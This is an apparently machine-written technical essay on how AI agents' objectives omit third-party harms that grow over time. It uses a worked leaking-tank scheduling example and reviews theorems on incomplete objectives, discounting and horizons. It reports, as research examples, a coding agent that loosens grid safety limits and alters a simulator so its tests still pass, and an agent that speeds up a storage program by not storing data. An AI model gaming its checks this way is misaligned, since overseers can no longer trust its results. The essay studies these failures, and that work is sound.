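# Specifying time-varying external harms in the objectives of AI agents

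## What an agent's objective leaves out, and why time matters

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses an action, observes what follows and chooses again. Its developer or user gives it an objective, which is a function that scores each possible course of events and that the agent tries to maximise or minimise. A plan can cause or permit losses to people and things that the objective does not score. These losses are external harms, a term borrowed from economics, and many of them change with time. A leak spreads while the owner compares quotes, and an infection passes from one person to the next while a planner waits for better data. If the objective covers only the agent's own task, waiting can score best because the objective omits the harm that the delay does to others.

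No single research field covers the whole problem. The model of the agent comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards. The idea of an external cost comes from economics, and most attempts to define harm come from philosophy. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares how computer scientists and lawyers define an agent, and finds that computer science has too little theory about third parties who deal with one. These third parties are a central concern in the law of agency.

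### The parts of a planning agent

Most technical work describes an agent with a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice that grew out of operations research in the 1950s. A state describes the world at one moment. In each state the agent has a set of actions, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A reward assigns a number to each action in each state. Control engineers write the reward as a cost and minimise it. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in any state.

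Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s is the state at each step, a is the action, R is the reward, and E is the average over possible random outcomes. An agent that plans ahead also needs a world model, its own representation of the transition rule. It uses this model to predict the total reward of each candidate plan and chooses the plan with the highest total. A loss can therefore influence the plan only if the world model predicts it and the reward function assigns it a value.

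Suppose an agent schedules the repair of a leaking tank. The state is the day and the size of the leak. The agent can wait or start the repair, and if it waits, the leak is larger the next day. Its objective is to minimise the contractor's bill. An agent built on a language model might receive all this as one English sentence asking for a cheap repair, and we would still have to ask what that sentence covers.

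The model is usually stationary, meaning that its transition and reward functions do not change over time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation on what happens when that assumption fails, lists it among the framework's key assumptions. A stationary model can still represent a growing harm if the modeller includes the size of the leak in the state, because a fixed reward function can then penalise a large leak more than a small one. Murphy notes that one can always expand the state to include whatever part of the past matters. In practice, though, somebody has to know that the size of the leak matters before it goes into the state.

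### External, harmful, and changing with time

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual economic definition of an external harm as an uncompensated cost on third parties that market prices do not reflect and the actor does not fully bear, but warns that no definition is canonical. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an economic model of firms that hand resources to AI agents, cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of one firm's agents imposing costs on another.

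A loss is external to an agent if the agent's objective has no term for it, and this test can give a different answer from the economist's. A court may make the tank's owner compensate the neighbours, so that their loss is no longer external to the owner, but it remains external to a scheduling agent that minimises only the repair bill. Or a developer may include the neighbours' losses in the objective even though nobody will ever charge the owner for them.

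A loss counts as a harm only in comparison with something else. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm as how much worse a person fares after the agent's action than the same person would have fared under a default action. Its opening example shows why counting final outcomes is not enough. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but doctors prefer the first because it kills nobody who would have lived without it. On this measure, the first treatment's expected harm is zero and the second's is 0.1, the probability that it kills a patient who would otherwise have recovered.

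In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. An event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse than that level. People may disagree about the right default, which Beckers and colleagues consider an advantage because it shows the source of a dispute about harm. But it makes writing an objective harder, because the formula doesn't supply the default and a person has to choose it.

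The harm rate is the external harm added per hour or per day. It may stay constant (a noisy pump), rise (a leak that widens its own hole), fall (a spill that evaporates) or jump (polluted water reaches a well). The harm so far is the sum of the rate over the time that has passed. The agent faces a scheduling problem when its choice of when to act, or how long to think first, affects the total harm.

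The standard example in AI safety involves a harm that does not change over time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box. Once the vase is broken, delay does not make the damage worse. A later survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, classifies the unwanted effects of an agent's actions by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and frequency. None of the seven describes how the harm changes while the agent works.

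### Who starts the harm, and whom lateness hurts

An agent can start a harm that repeats. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that misreads a vendor's web page and places forty orders before anyone looks. The orders alter the vendor's books, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, and may put workers at risk if the product is safety-critical. None of those parties had agreed to let the agent buy anything. A clerk who misreads the page makes one bad order, but the agent repeats the mistake until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, so the harm continues even if each order does no more harm than the last.

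The scheduling agent only delays the repair of a tank it did not damage, and whether that delay counts as harm depends on the default. If the default is that nobody ever repairs the tank, a repair on day 10 harms no one on the measure of Richens and colleagues, since the neighbours end up better off than they would have been. If the default is an immediate repair, everything they lose before day 10 is harm done by the agent. Beckers and colleagues allow an omission to be a cause, giving the example of a person who promises to water a neighbour's plants and then doesn't.

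One fair objection is that penalizing agents for harms they merely fail to stop would make every agent answerable for every leak in the city. The promise in the plant example suggests limiting the penalty to agents that have taken on the task, as the scheduling agent has taken on the repair. While it holds the job, probably nobody else will do it. In any case, a planner doesn't have to decide who is to blame. If the neighbours' loss depends on the start date, it is relevant to choosing the date, whoever made the hole. Comparing the agent's choice with doing nothing is especially misleading here. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates the problem with a car on a highway, where an agent in control that does nothing will likely crash.

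Lateness can also harm more than one party. The developer of a delivery agent will normally have considered that a late parcel annoys the customer. Lindner and colleagues divide a reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings in general. Designers find the task part relatively easy to anticipate. A third party's loss from delay belongs to the second part, where errors are more likely because it has to cover everything else that could go wrong.

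Sometimes delay harms both the owner and the neighbours. If the tank's repair became more expensive every day, an agent that minimised the bill would start at once and protect the neighbours, even though its objective leaves them out. The danger arises when waiting saves the owner money, because the same agent would then delay the repair.

### The leaking tank in numbers

Let the agent start the repair on any day t from 0 to 10. The repair costs 1000 − 50t, since the contractor charges less for a later slot. Until the repair starts, the leak harms the neighbours by 10 × 1.3^k on day k: 10 on day 0, 13 on day 1, and 30% more each day after that. The repair stops the leak on the day it begins. A start on day t therefore leaves the neighbours with the harm of days 0 to t − 1, which comes to

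H(t) = 10 × (1.3^t − 1) / 0.3

An agent whose objective is to minimise the repair bill picks day 10, when the repair is cheapest at 500. Its objective leaves out the neighbours' loss of about 426, which brings the total to about 926. An agent that minimises the bill plus the neighbours' loss picks day 7, when the bill is 650 and the neighbours lose about 176, for a total of about 826.

| Start day | Repair bill | Harm to neighbours | Total | Harm added by one more day's wait |
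|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 10 |
| 5 | 750 | 90 | 840 | 37 |
| 6 | 700 | 128 | 828 | 48 |
| 7 | 650 | 176 | 826 | 63 |
| 8 | 600 | 239 | 839 | 82 |
| 10 | 500 | 426 | 926 | none: last slot |

One can find day 7 without computing every total. Each day of waiting saves 50 and adds that day's harm, so the agent should wait another day only while the harm is below 50. On day 6 the harm is about 48, so waiting is still slightly better. On day 7 it is about 63, so the repair should start. This day-by-day rule works here because the saving is constant and the harm only rises. If the harm were 60 on day 0 and zero afterwards, the rule would start the repair immediately, although waiting ten days would save 500 and add only 60 in harm.

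Moving from day 10 to day 7 costs the owner 150 and reduces the neighbours' loss by about 250. Adding the two columns assumes that a unit of loss counts the same whoever bears it, and that someone has expressed the neighbours' loss in the same units as the bill.

How the harm changes over time matters as well as its total. If the leak had caused a steady 42.6 of harm a day, the total over ten days would still have been 426. But each day of waiting would then have saved more than the harm it added, so day 10 would have been the right choice even counting the harm to the neighbours. The agent that minimises only the bill goes wrong because the harm starts small and grows past the daily saving partway through the wait.

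### Four places where the harm can drop out

An outsider who only sees the repair crew arrive on day 10 cannot tell which part of the agent failed. The agent's objective or world model may omit the harm, the agent may give the future too little weight, or it may lose track of how much time has passed. Each failure needs a different remedy.

Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and that better learning does not fix this. An agent that minimises the repair bill could exactly forecast the harm of 426 to the neighbours and still choose day 10.

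If the objective now includes the neighbours' loss, but the world model holds the leak at its day-0 rate of 10, each day of waiting seems to add 10 to that loss and save 50. The agent again picks day 10, expecting a total of 600, but the true total is 926. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this kind of harm can occur even when the objective is legitimate. In one of their examples, self-driving cars in Boston stopped and waited for seagulls that would not move from the street. Avoiding obstacles was the right aim, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving.

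A harm that comes late can have little or no effect on an agent's choices, even if the objective scores it and the world model predicts it. Many agents apply a discount factor below 1, which shrinks rewards more the later they come, or ignore everything beyond a horizon. Both methods most underweight harms that do most of their damage in the last days.

The agent may also ignore the time that passes while it decides. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that people often use Markov decision processes as if the world stood still while the agent selects an action. That assumption suits board games but fails where the surroundings keep changing. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls it the assumption of a "pause-able" environment, and mentions planning with a complex model as a case where it breaks down. Suppose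 the scheduling agent has the full objective, the correct growth rate and no discounting, but spends three days collecting quotes and computing. It plans as if it were still day 0 and decides to start in seven days, so the crew arrives on day 10 instead of day 7.

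## When optimisation runs on an incomplete objective

Leaving the neighbours out of the objective does not always hurt them, since the cheapest plan may also suit them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when such an omission must eventually cause harm if the agent keeps optimising. Because resources are limited, past a certain point the agent can improve what its objective counts only by taking resources from what it leaves out.

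### Two theorems about missing attributes

In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state s is a list of L numbers, one per attribute. The person's true utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A constraint function C(s) also rises with every attribute, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

The person cannot change the world directly and has to work through a robot. Listing everything of value would take too long, so the robot's objective covers only J of the attributes, with J < L. The robot then changes the state bit by bit:

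s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du

Here f is the rate at which the robot changes each attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that every state along the robot's route is possible and that the objective eventually climbs to its highest attainable value, or rises without limit if it has none.

If a robot settles at some final state s\*, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum there (Theorem 1), so s\*ₖ = bₖ for each missing attribute k. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so the robot would not have settled at s\*.

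That may do little damage if the minimum is tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. Take all the states that satisfy the constraint and have a utility of at least u:

K(u) = { s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

A set like this is compact if it contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. K(u) is compact for every u if and only if the following holds for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing objective on fewer than L attributes, and every missing attribute k: there is a threshold B such that, whenever bₖ < B, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to u or lower. (If the objective's value keeps fluctuating, the guarantee is weaker, and utility only has to return to about u or lower again and again.)

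Compactness guarantees that some state in K(u) scores highest on the robot's objective. If attribute k can fall far enough, the robot can beat that score by sacrificing a little more of k. A robot that keeps raising its score therefore has to leave K(u), and outside K(u) the utility is below u. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

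Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the effect of an incomplete objective with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system optimises, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the designer ends with a loss whichever two attributes the objective contains.

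Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. Moving all four to 5 raises the total to 20, the most the constraint allows. This also raises the robot's objective, the sum of revenue and engagement, from 6 to 10. But that objective can still reach about 14.1 if diversity and well-being drop to zero. The true total would then also be about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

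### What the theorems do not cover

The recommendation example illustrates the fall but not an unlimited loss, because its constraint keeps every score between −10 and 10. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that a floor on the attributes missing from the objective can prevent optimisation from leaving the person worse off. In his example the attributes are happiness x and beauty y, neither can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness of about 4.25 and beauty of zero. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Theorem 2 establishes only that optimisation would be ruinous if the floor were low enough.

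Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If utility has a lower bound, every state that satisfies the constraint has at least that utility, and the set of those states is unbounded. Yet an agent can still do harm when utility has a lower bound. For example, it can ruin the neighbours' well, which cannot then get any worse. Both theorems also describe the long run without giving a rate, so the tank's owner cannot use them to predict what will happen in the next ten days. Nor do the theorems cover an objective that counts every attribute but weights some of them wrongly.

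For a growing harm the most important gap is a different one. In the model only the robot changes the world. If f is zero, nothing moves, and all harm comes from resources that the robot diverts. The scheduling agent does make a trade of this kind, because it saves the owner money at the expense of the neighbours' water. But the terms of the trade get worse every day without any action by the agent. A model of the leak would need another term in the rate of change:

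ds/dt = f(t) + g(s, t)

where g is what the world does by itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove nothing about this equation, and at least one of their results fails under it. They consider a worst-case robot, which might destroy a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in its objective. The person's best guaranteed result is then to switch it off at once and come out even. With a leaking tank, switching the agent off guarantees a loss unless somebody else arranges the repair.

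Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, do give unaided change a formal place. They add to the Markov decision process a separate transition rule for the world without the agent. The expected value of that course of events is the baseline value, V₀, and an agent that does worse is detrimental. To tell a broken vase from a catastrophe they use a second reference point, V⊥, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

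V ≤ V₀ − η (V₀ − V⊥)

In their grid-world example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half. Nearly half of the 7.8 comes from improvements that people are expected to keep making without the agent. A leak, by contrast, lowers the baseline. If nobody else would have mended the tank, even a repair on day 10 counts as beneficial; similarly, the measure of Richens and colleagues counts it as harmless. The definition separates disasters from lesser losses, but an objective that has to penalise delay needs a finer measure.

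### Freezing the rest of the world

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. For both, they keep the compactness condition and assume that utility is smooth and concave and that the constraint is smooth and convex.

One remedy is to limit the robot's impact by requiring it to hold every missing attribute at its starting value while it improves the others. Its objective is then the true utility with the missing attributes fixed at those values, so each gain in the objective is an equal gain in utility. The proof assumes that a robot can avoid disturbing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this a difficult problem, and impact penalties are largely an attempt to solve it.

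With a leak, the instruction to keep the rest of the world unchanged has two readings. If the agent must keep the neighbours' water as it was on day 0, it has to start the repair at once. The bill is then 1000, more than the total of 926 that results from ignoring the neighbours. If the agent must only refrain from touching the water, it can let the leak run. Neither reading leads the agent to choose day 7, because the instruction holds the missing attribute constant instead of assigning it a cost.

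### Changing the objective at intervals

The other remedy lets the person revise the objective. After each interval of length δ, the person reviews what has happened so far and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off.

To get a positive guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replace the worst-case robot with an "efficient" one, which gives up a missing attribute only in order to gain on one that its objective counts. The person then has to choose which J attributes to include. The best choice is the J attributes with the highest sensitivity,

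(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on attribute i. Theorem 3 guarantees that, close enough to the current state, any efficient gain in this objective is also a gain in true utility. The person can then string such steps together. If the robot's speed stays below ε, the world moves by at most εδ between reviews, and improvement is certain as long as that distance stays inside the region where the guarantee holds. The guarantee runs out once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes matter equally. Combining frequent revision with frozen attributes gets further and converges on the best possible state.

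These results rest on demanding assumptions about the person, who must see the whole state, know the sensitivities and be able to change the objective without obstruction from the robot. A harm that grows on its own adds two difficulties. First, how much the world changes between reviews now depends on the speed of the leak as well as the speed of the robot, and the leak accelerates. Second, slowing the robot down was a safeguard in the original model, but it may make things worse if the robot is arranging the repair.

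The choice of attributes also starts to go out of date as soon as the person makes it. Sensitivity measures how much an attribute matters on the day of the review, and the new objective holds everything else fixed at that day's values. A leak that does the neighbours 10 units of harm a day may be left out, although a week later it will do them 63 units a day. A reviewer facing growing harms would do better to rank them by their expected size at the next review.

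### How long the tank can leak between reviews

Suppose the contractor has no last slot and each day of waiting saves the owner another 50. An agent that minimises the bill will then postpone the repair until someone adds the neighbours' loss to its objective. If the leak starts just after a review, it runs for the whole review interval before anyone corrects the objective. If the harm is 10 on the first day and grows by 30% a day, the losses are as follows.

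| Days between reviews | Loss if the leak starts just after a review | Average loss if it is equally likely to start on any day | Loss from a steady harm of 10 a day over the whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| 7 | 176 | 76 | 70 |
| 14 | 1,279 | 363 | 140 |

Going from weekly to fortnightly reviews multiplies the loss from this leak by more than seven, whereas it would only double the loss from a steady harm. The second week of waiting saves the owner 350 but causes the neighbours about 1,103 in harm. After a weekly review, the corrected agent would start the repair immediately, because the next day's harm of 63 already exceeds the 50 saved by waiting.

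One can also fix the largest acceptable loss, X, and solve for the interval:

t = ln(1 + 0.3X/10) / ln 1.3

A loss limit of 100 allows about 5.3 days between reviews, and a limit of 200 allows about 7.4. Doubling the limit therefore adds only about two days, and it can never add more than 2.6 days, the time in which the daily harm doubles. The leak also continues during any delay after the review, so if the crew needs two days to arrive, a weekly review permits nine days of leaking and a loss of 320.

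The interval between revisions of the objective has to be short compared with the time the harm takes to double. A person can easily revise the objective often enough for a harm that doubles in a year, but periodic revision hardly helps with one that doubles in an hour, so the objective has to include that harm from the start.

A review can also start when new evidence appears, instead of on a fixed date. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar process for software that AI agents write. In an inner loop, an agent revises its program until the tests accept it, while the requirements stay fixed. In an outer loop, people use evidence from the deployed program to revise the requirements, the tests or the assumptions about the environment. For example, a company may realise only after an agent has paid out a large refund that such refunds need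 human approval. Such evidence can prompt an early review, but a harm that starts small produces little evidence in its first days, when it would be easiest to stop. Krentsel and colleagues also expect human judgment to become one of the two main bottlenecks, which would limit how often people can carry out reviews.

### Objectives that are almost complete

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that bringing an agent's objective closer to what people want guarantees very little by itself. The paper calls an objective catastrophic if optimising it with ever greater power drives human value to its lowest level, whatever method of optimisation the agent uses. It then examines how closely an objective must match human values to rule out its being catastrophic.

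In a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, the agent's value function must match the human one in every state. The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent could agree on the first three but value the crash at 1. It would pass any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the states, and then crash the trains. If people do regard some states as perfect, the test can be somewhat looser. In a continuous world, no tolerance above zero is strict enough, because the agent's value function could match the human one except for a spike at the worst point, thin enough for the test to miss.

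Another of their theorems is more relevant to the tank. It covers agents that count every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. A combination of attributes is efficient if improving one attribute means giving up some of another. If the possible combinations are bounded and people value at least one efficient combination at η or less, then some objective that counts all the right attributes will lead the agent to a result worth no more than η. For example, a restaurant agent whose objective counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction can still end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

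The scheduling example shows how low a weight must be to have no effect on the agent's plan. In the original set-up, the last slot is on day 10. Suppose the agent counts each unit of the neighbours' loss as w units of the owner's money. The leak does about 106 of harm on day 9, so the agent waits for the last slot whenever 106w is less than 50. Any weight below about 0.47 therefore produces the same plan as leaving the neighbours out. A developer who included their loss at 40% of its value could find the term in the objective and still get the crew on day 10.

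A misplaced reward can have a similar effect when it accumulates over time. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent receives a large reward M for reaching the real goal, but then spends a very long time in a state that gives little reward. If the objective wrongly assigns a reward of M/20 to an intermediate step, the policy with the highest average reward stays at that step forever. A scheduling agent that received a small reward for each quote it collected might likewise keep collecting quotes while the tank leaked.

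The best reply to Cross and colleagues' results is one they supply themselves: they prove only that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They also concede that the objective with the thin spike is not a natural one. Estimating the likelihood would require assumptions about which objectives training tends to produce, and their model contains none. The result about wrong trade-offs seems harder to dismiss, since a wrong weight is an ordinary mistake.

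*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) addresses incompleteness differently, by replacing the single objective with a family of partial ones, each with its own data and its own limit on acceptable loss. It examines when success on the observed objectives carries over to unobserved ones. One objective in the family could cap the neighbours' loss. If nobody thought to include it, the neighbours' protection would depend on whether success on the observed objectives carried over to this one.

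### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to measure how much information a safe objective needs. By "consequentialist" they mean an objective that scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and a highly capable agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximises the objective. For the result to reach a safety threshold V†, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

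(1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

Here v is close to the value obtained by optimising an objective unrelated to those preferences. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as v approaches zero. It is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The number p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome. If p is small, the designer has to supply a long list of safe alternatives, because most of them may be out of reach.

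Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its objective counts outages and simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list. They suggest that identifying one outcome might take terabytes of data and that the list might include millions or billions of outcomes.

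Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the parameter values. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. For D alone to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, v would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Such a small v may be reasonable if an outcome is an enormous record of events and nearly all such records are worthless noise. But the theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who rejects one blackout gives the agent no information about a nearly identical one. Real harms are more regular, and someone who knows how much the leak harms the neighbours on day 8 can make a good guess about day 9.

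Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between them. They argue that the list of alternatives can stay just as long, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave other kinds of generalisation to later work. They also prove that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information there is an objective and a limit on the agent's optimisation that together do better than the best policy chosen without information.

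Their theorem applies only to an objective fixed in advance, and they name continual updating as a promising remedy but leave open when it works. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the guarantee that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for periodic revision. However, both models assume that inaction is safe. That assumption fits a coding agent, which leaves the grid as it was if it does nothing, but not a scheduling agent whose inaction lets a leak keep growing.

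*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a more general reply. It accepts that agents will probably be misaligned to some degree, but objects that we would have to show misalignment in a much stronger sense to conclude that they will permanently disempower humanity. This is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts of disaster. The objection matters less for everyday external harms, since a slightly wrong objective is enough for the scheduling agent to cost the neighbours 250 more than it should.

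### A better forecast does not add the missing cost

Some of these failures come from incomplete requirements rather than poor foresight, so more capable agents would not necessarily outgrow them. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish the requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from the model gap, between the real environment and the one the developer assumed. In one case they discuss, an agent had to speed up a program for storing data. It made the program six times faster by not storing the data, since the test values were predictable and the program could regenerate them on demand. More realistic test data would have narrowed the model gap, but the written requirements would still not have included an instruction to store what users supply.

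The same holds for the scheduling agent and its forecast of the leak, but better prediction can help indirectly. If the agent reports that its plan will cause 426 in harm to the neighbours, an owner who cares about this harm has a reason to revise the objective before day 10.

This indirect route fails if the agent never forecasts the loss. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learned world models lead to unsafe decisions, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Some agents learn a world model that predicts only what their task requires. For example, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero plans with a model that predicts rewards and good moves without reconstructing what the system sees. Such a model can represent two situations identically because they lead to the same reward, even though they differ in a fact that matters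 for safety.

A scheduling agent trained in this way to predict repair bills might have no variable for the size of the leak, because the contractor's price depends only on the date. The omission in the objective would then have caused another in the world model. If a reviewer added the neighbours' loss to the objective on day 7, the agent could not predict that loss until the reviewer also extended the world model, and the leak would keep growing in the meantime.

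## How discounting, horizons and clocks hide a growing harm

Suppose a reviewer has made both corrections, so that the scheduling agent's objective includes the neighbours' loss and its world model predicts the leak correctly. Discounting or a short horizon can still hide most of the loss, and an agent that plans repeatedly can lose track of how old the leak is.

### What a growing harm is worth today

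With a discount factor γ, the agent multiplies whatever happens k steps from now by γ^k. Take a harm of h in the present step that grows by a factor g with each further step. After k steps the harm is h × g^k, which the agent counts as h × (γg)^k. Adding up all the steps gives a geometric series:

present value = h + hγg + h(γg)² + … = h / (1 − γg), if γg < 1

If γg is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the sum has no limit.

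Suppose each step is a year and γ is 1/1.05, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. A harm that stays at 1 unit a year has a present value of 21. If the harm grows by 3% a year, the present value is 52.5; at 4% it is 105, and at 5% it is infinite. When the growth rate is close to the interest rate, an error of one percentage point in the growth rate can double the present value or make it meaningless.

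As long as the discounted sum is finite, harm in the distant future adds very little to it. At γ = 0.99, a harm that starts at h and grows by 0.5% per step reaches 147h after 1,000 steps, but the agent counts it as only about 0.006h. All the harm from step 1,000 onwards adds about 1.25h to the present value, so the agent would give up no more than that to prevent it.

The length of a step matters as much as the factor. Suppose the scheduling agent applies the same daily factor to the bill and to the neighbours' loss. Waiting from day t to day t + 1 makes the bill 50 smaller and also moves it a day further off, so it saves

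50 + (1 − γ)(950 − 50t)

The agent waits as long as this is more than the day's harm.

| Discount factor per day | Start day | Bill plus neighbours' loss, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 | 826 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 839 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 870 |
| 0.79 | 10 | 926 |

A discount factor of 0.99 an hour compounds to about 0.79 a day, the seemingly extreme value in the last row. If a developer copies the common setting of 0.99 from an agent that decides once a day to one that decides every hour, the hourly agent will choose the same plan as if its objective had left out the neighbours.

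The usual reasons for discounting have little to do with third parties. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, add that a constant factor can represent a fixed interest rate, or a fixed chance at each step that the agent dies, after which future rewards no longer count. But the neighbours go on losing water after the agent stops running. Lattimore and Hutter also mention that the risks of waiting can be put into the model of the environment instead of an explicit discount. A designer could, for example, model the chance that the contractor goes out of business and leave the harm at full weight. In the tank's case, the sum stays finite without discounting because the repair ends the leak.

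### Harm that falls after the horizon

Suppose the contractor also offers a patch for 300 that holds until day 12 and then fails. An agent with the full objective and a horizon of day 10 counts a cost of 300 and no harm. The best real repair costs 826 in total, so the agent chooses the patch, no matter how much damage the leak would do from day 12 on.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this incentive with two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can't leave and receives a penalty of 1 at every step. Because the episode ends after T steps, the best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, collecting the reward and avoiding the penalties.

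An agent can learn this only if it knows how much time is left. Without that information, it can't tell the last step from any other, and the best it can do is stay in A. Pardo and colleagues argue that when a task really ends at T, the state should include the remaining time, because two situations that differ only in the time left have different futures. Including it significantly improved learning on a set of simulated control tasks. A hopping robot also learned to throw itself forward just before the cut-off, gaining distance even though it would have fallen after the end.

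In another of their tests, the agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of hitting oncoming traffic. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With one slot to go and plenty of time, staying in the queue is best, but with one slot and one step left, overtaking raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. The agent that was given the remaining time learned to adjust its overtaking accordingly. If it crashes, it loses only its chance of the reward, because the objective doesn't count harm to the oncoming driver. Telling an agent its deadline can therefore increase an external harm.

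When a time limit exists only to make training easier, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the final state to the score, rather than scoring the episode as if nothing followed the cut-off. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, being in B forever is worth −100. Jumping to B at the last step is then worth 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent stays in A. With this correction, a hopping robot trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

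Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that end at T from tasks that continue. The tank fits neither description well, because the agent's job may end on day 10 while the neighbours' loss continues. In that case the agent's own reward should stop at T, and the objective needs a final penalty only for the harm that happens afterwards. The penalty is only as accurate as the estimate of that harm. They also warn that short episodes from a fixed starting point may never reach some states, and suggest varying the start. If every training episode began with a fresh leak and lasted ten days, the agent would never see what a leak does on day 15, so some episodes would have to begin with an older leak.

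A horizon that moves forward with the agent causes a different failure. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one, though the reward stays below 1. It looks only two steps ahead, so it decides to wait one step and then collect 2/3. One step later it sees another, slightly larger reward a step away and waits again, so it never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter point out that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, apparently without serious trouble, presumably because most strategic games do not reward waiting the way a contractor whose price falls every day does.

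### A clock that restarts with every plan

An agent can give the future its full weight and still misjudge the harm if it measures the leak's age from the wrong moment. Suppose the scheduling agent uses the full, undiscounted objective and makes a new plan every morning. Its formula for the harm is 10 × 1.3^k, but k counts days from the present instead of days since the leak began. On day 0 the two counts are equal, and the agent plans to start on day 7. On day 1 the formula restarts at 10, so the best start date again seems to be seven days away.

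| Morning of day | Harm the agent expects today | Actual harm today | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | day 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | day 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | day 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 63 | day 10 |
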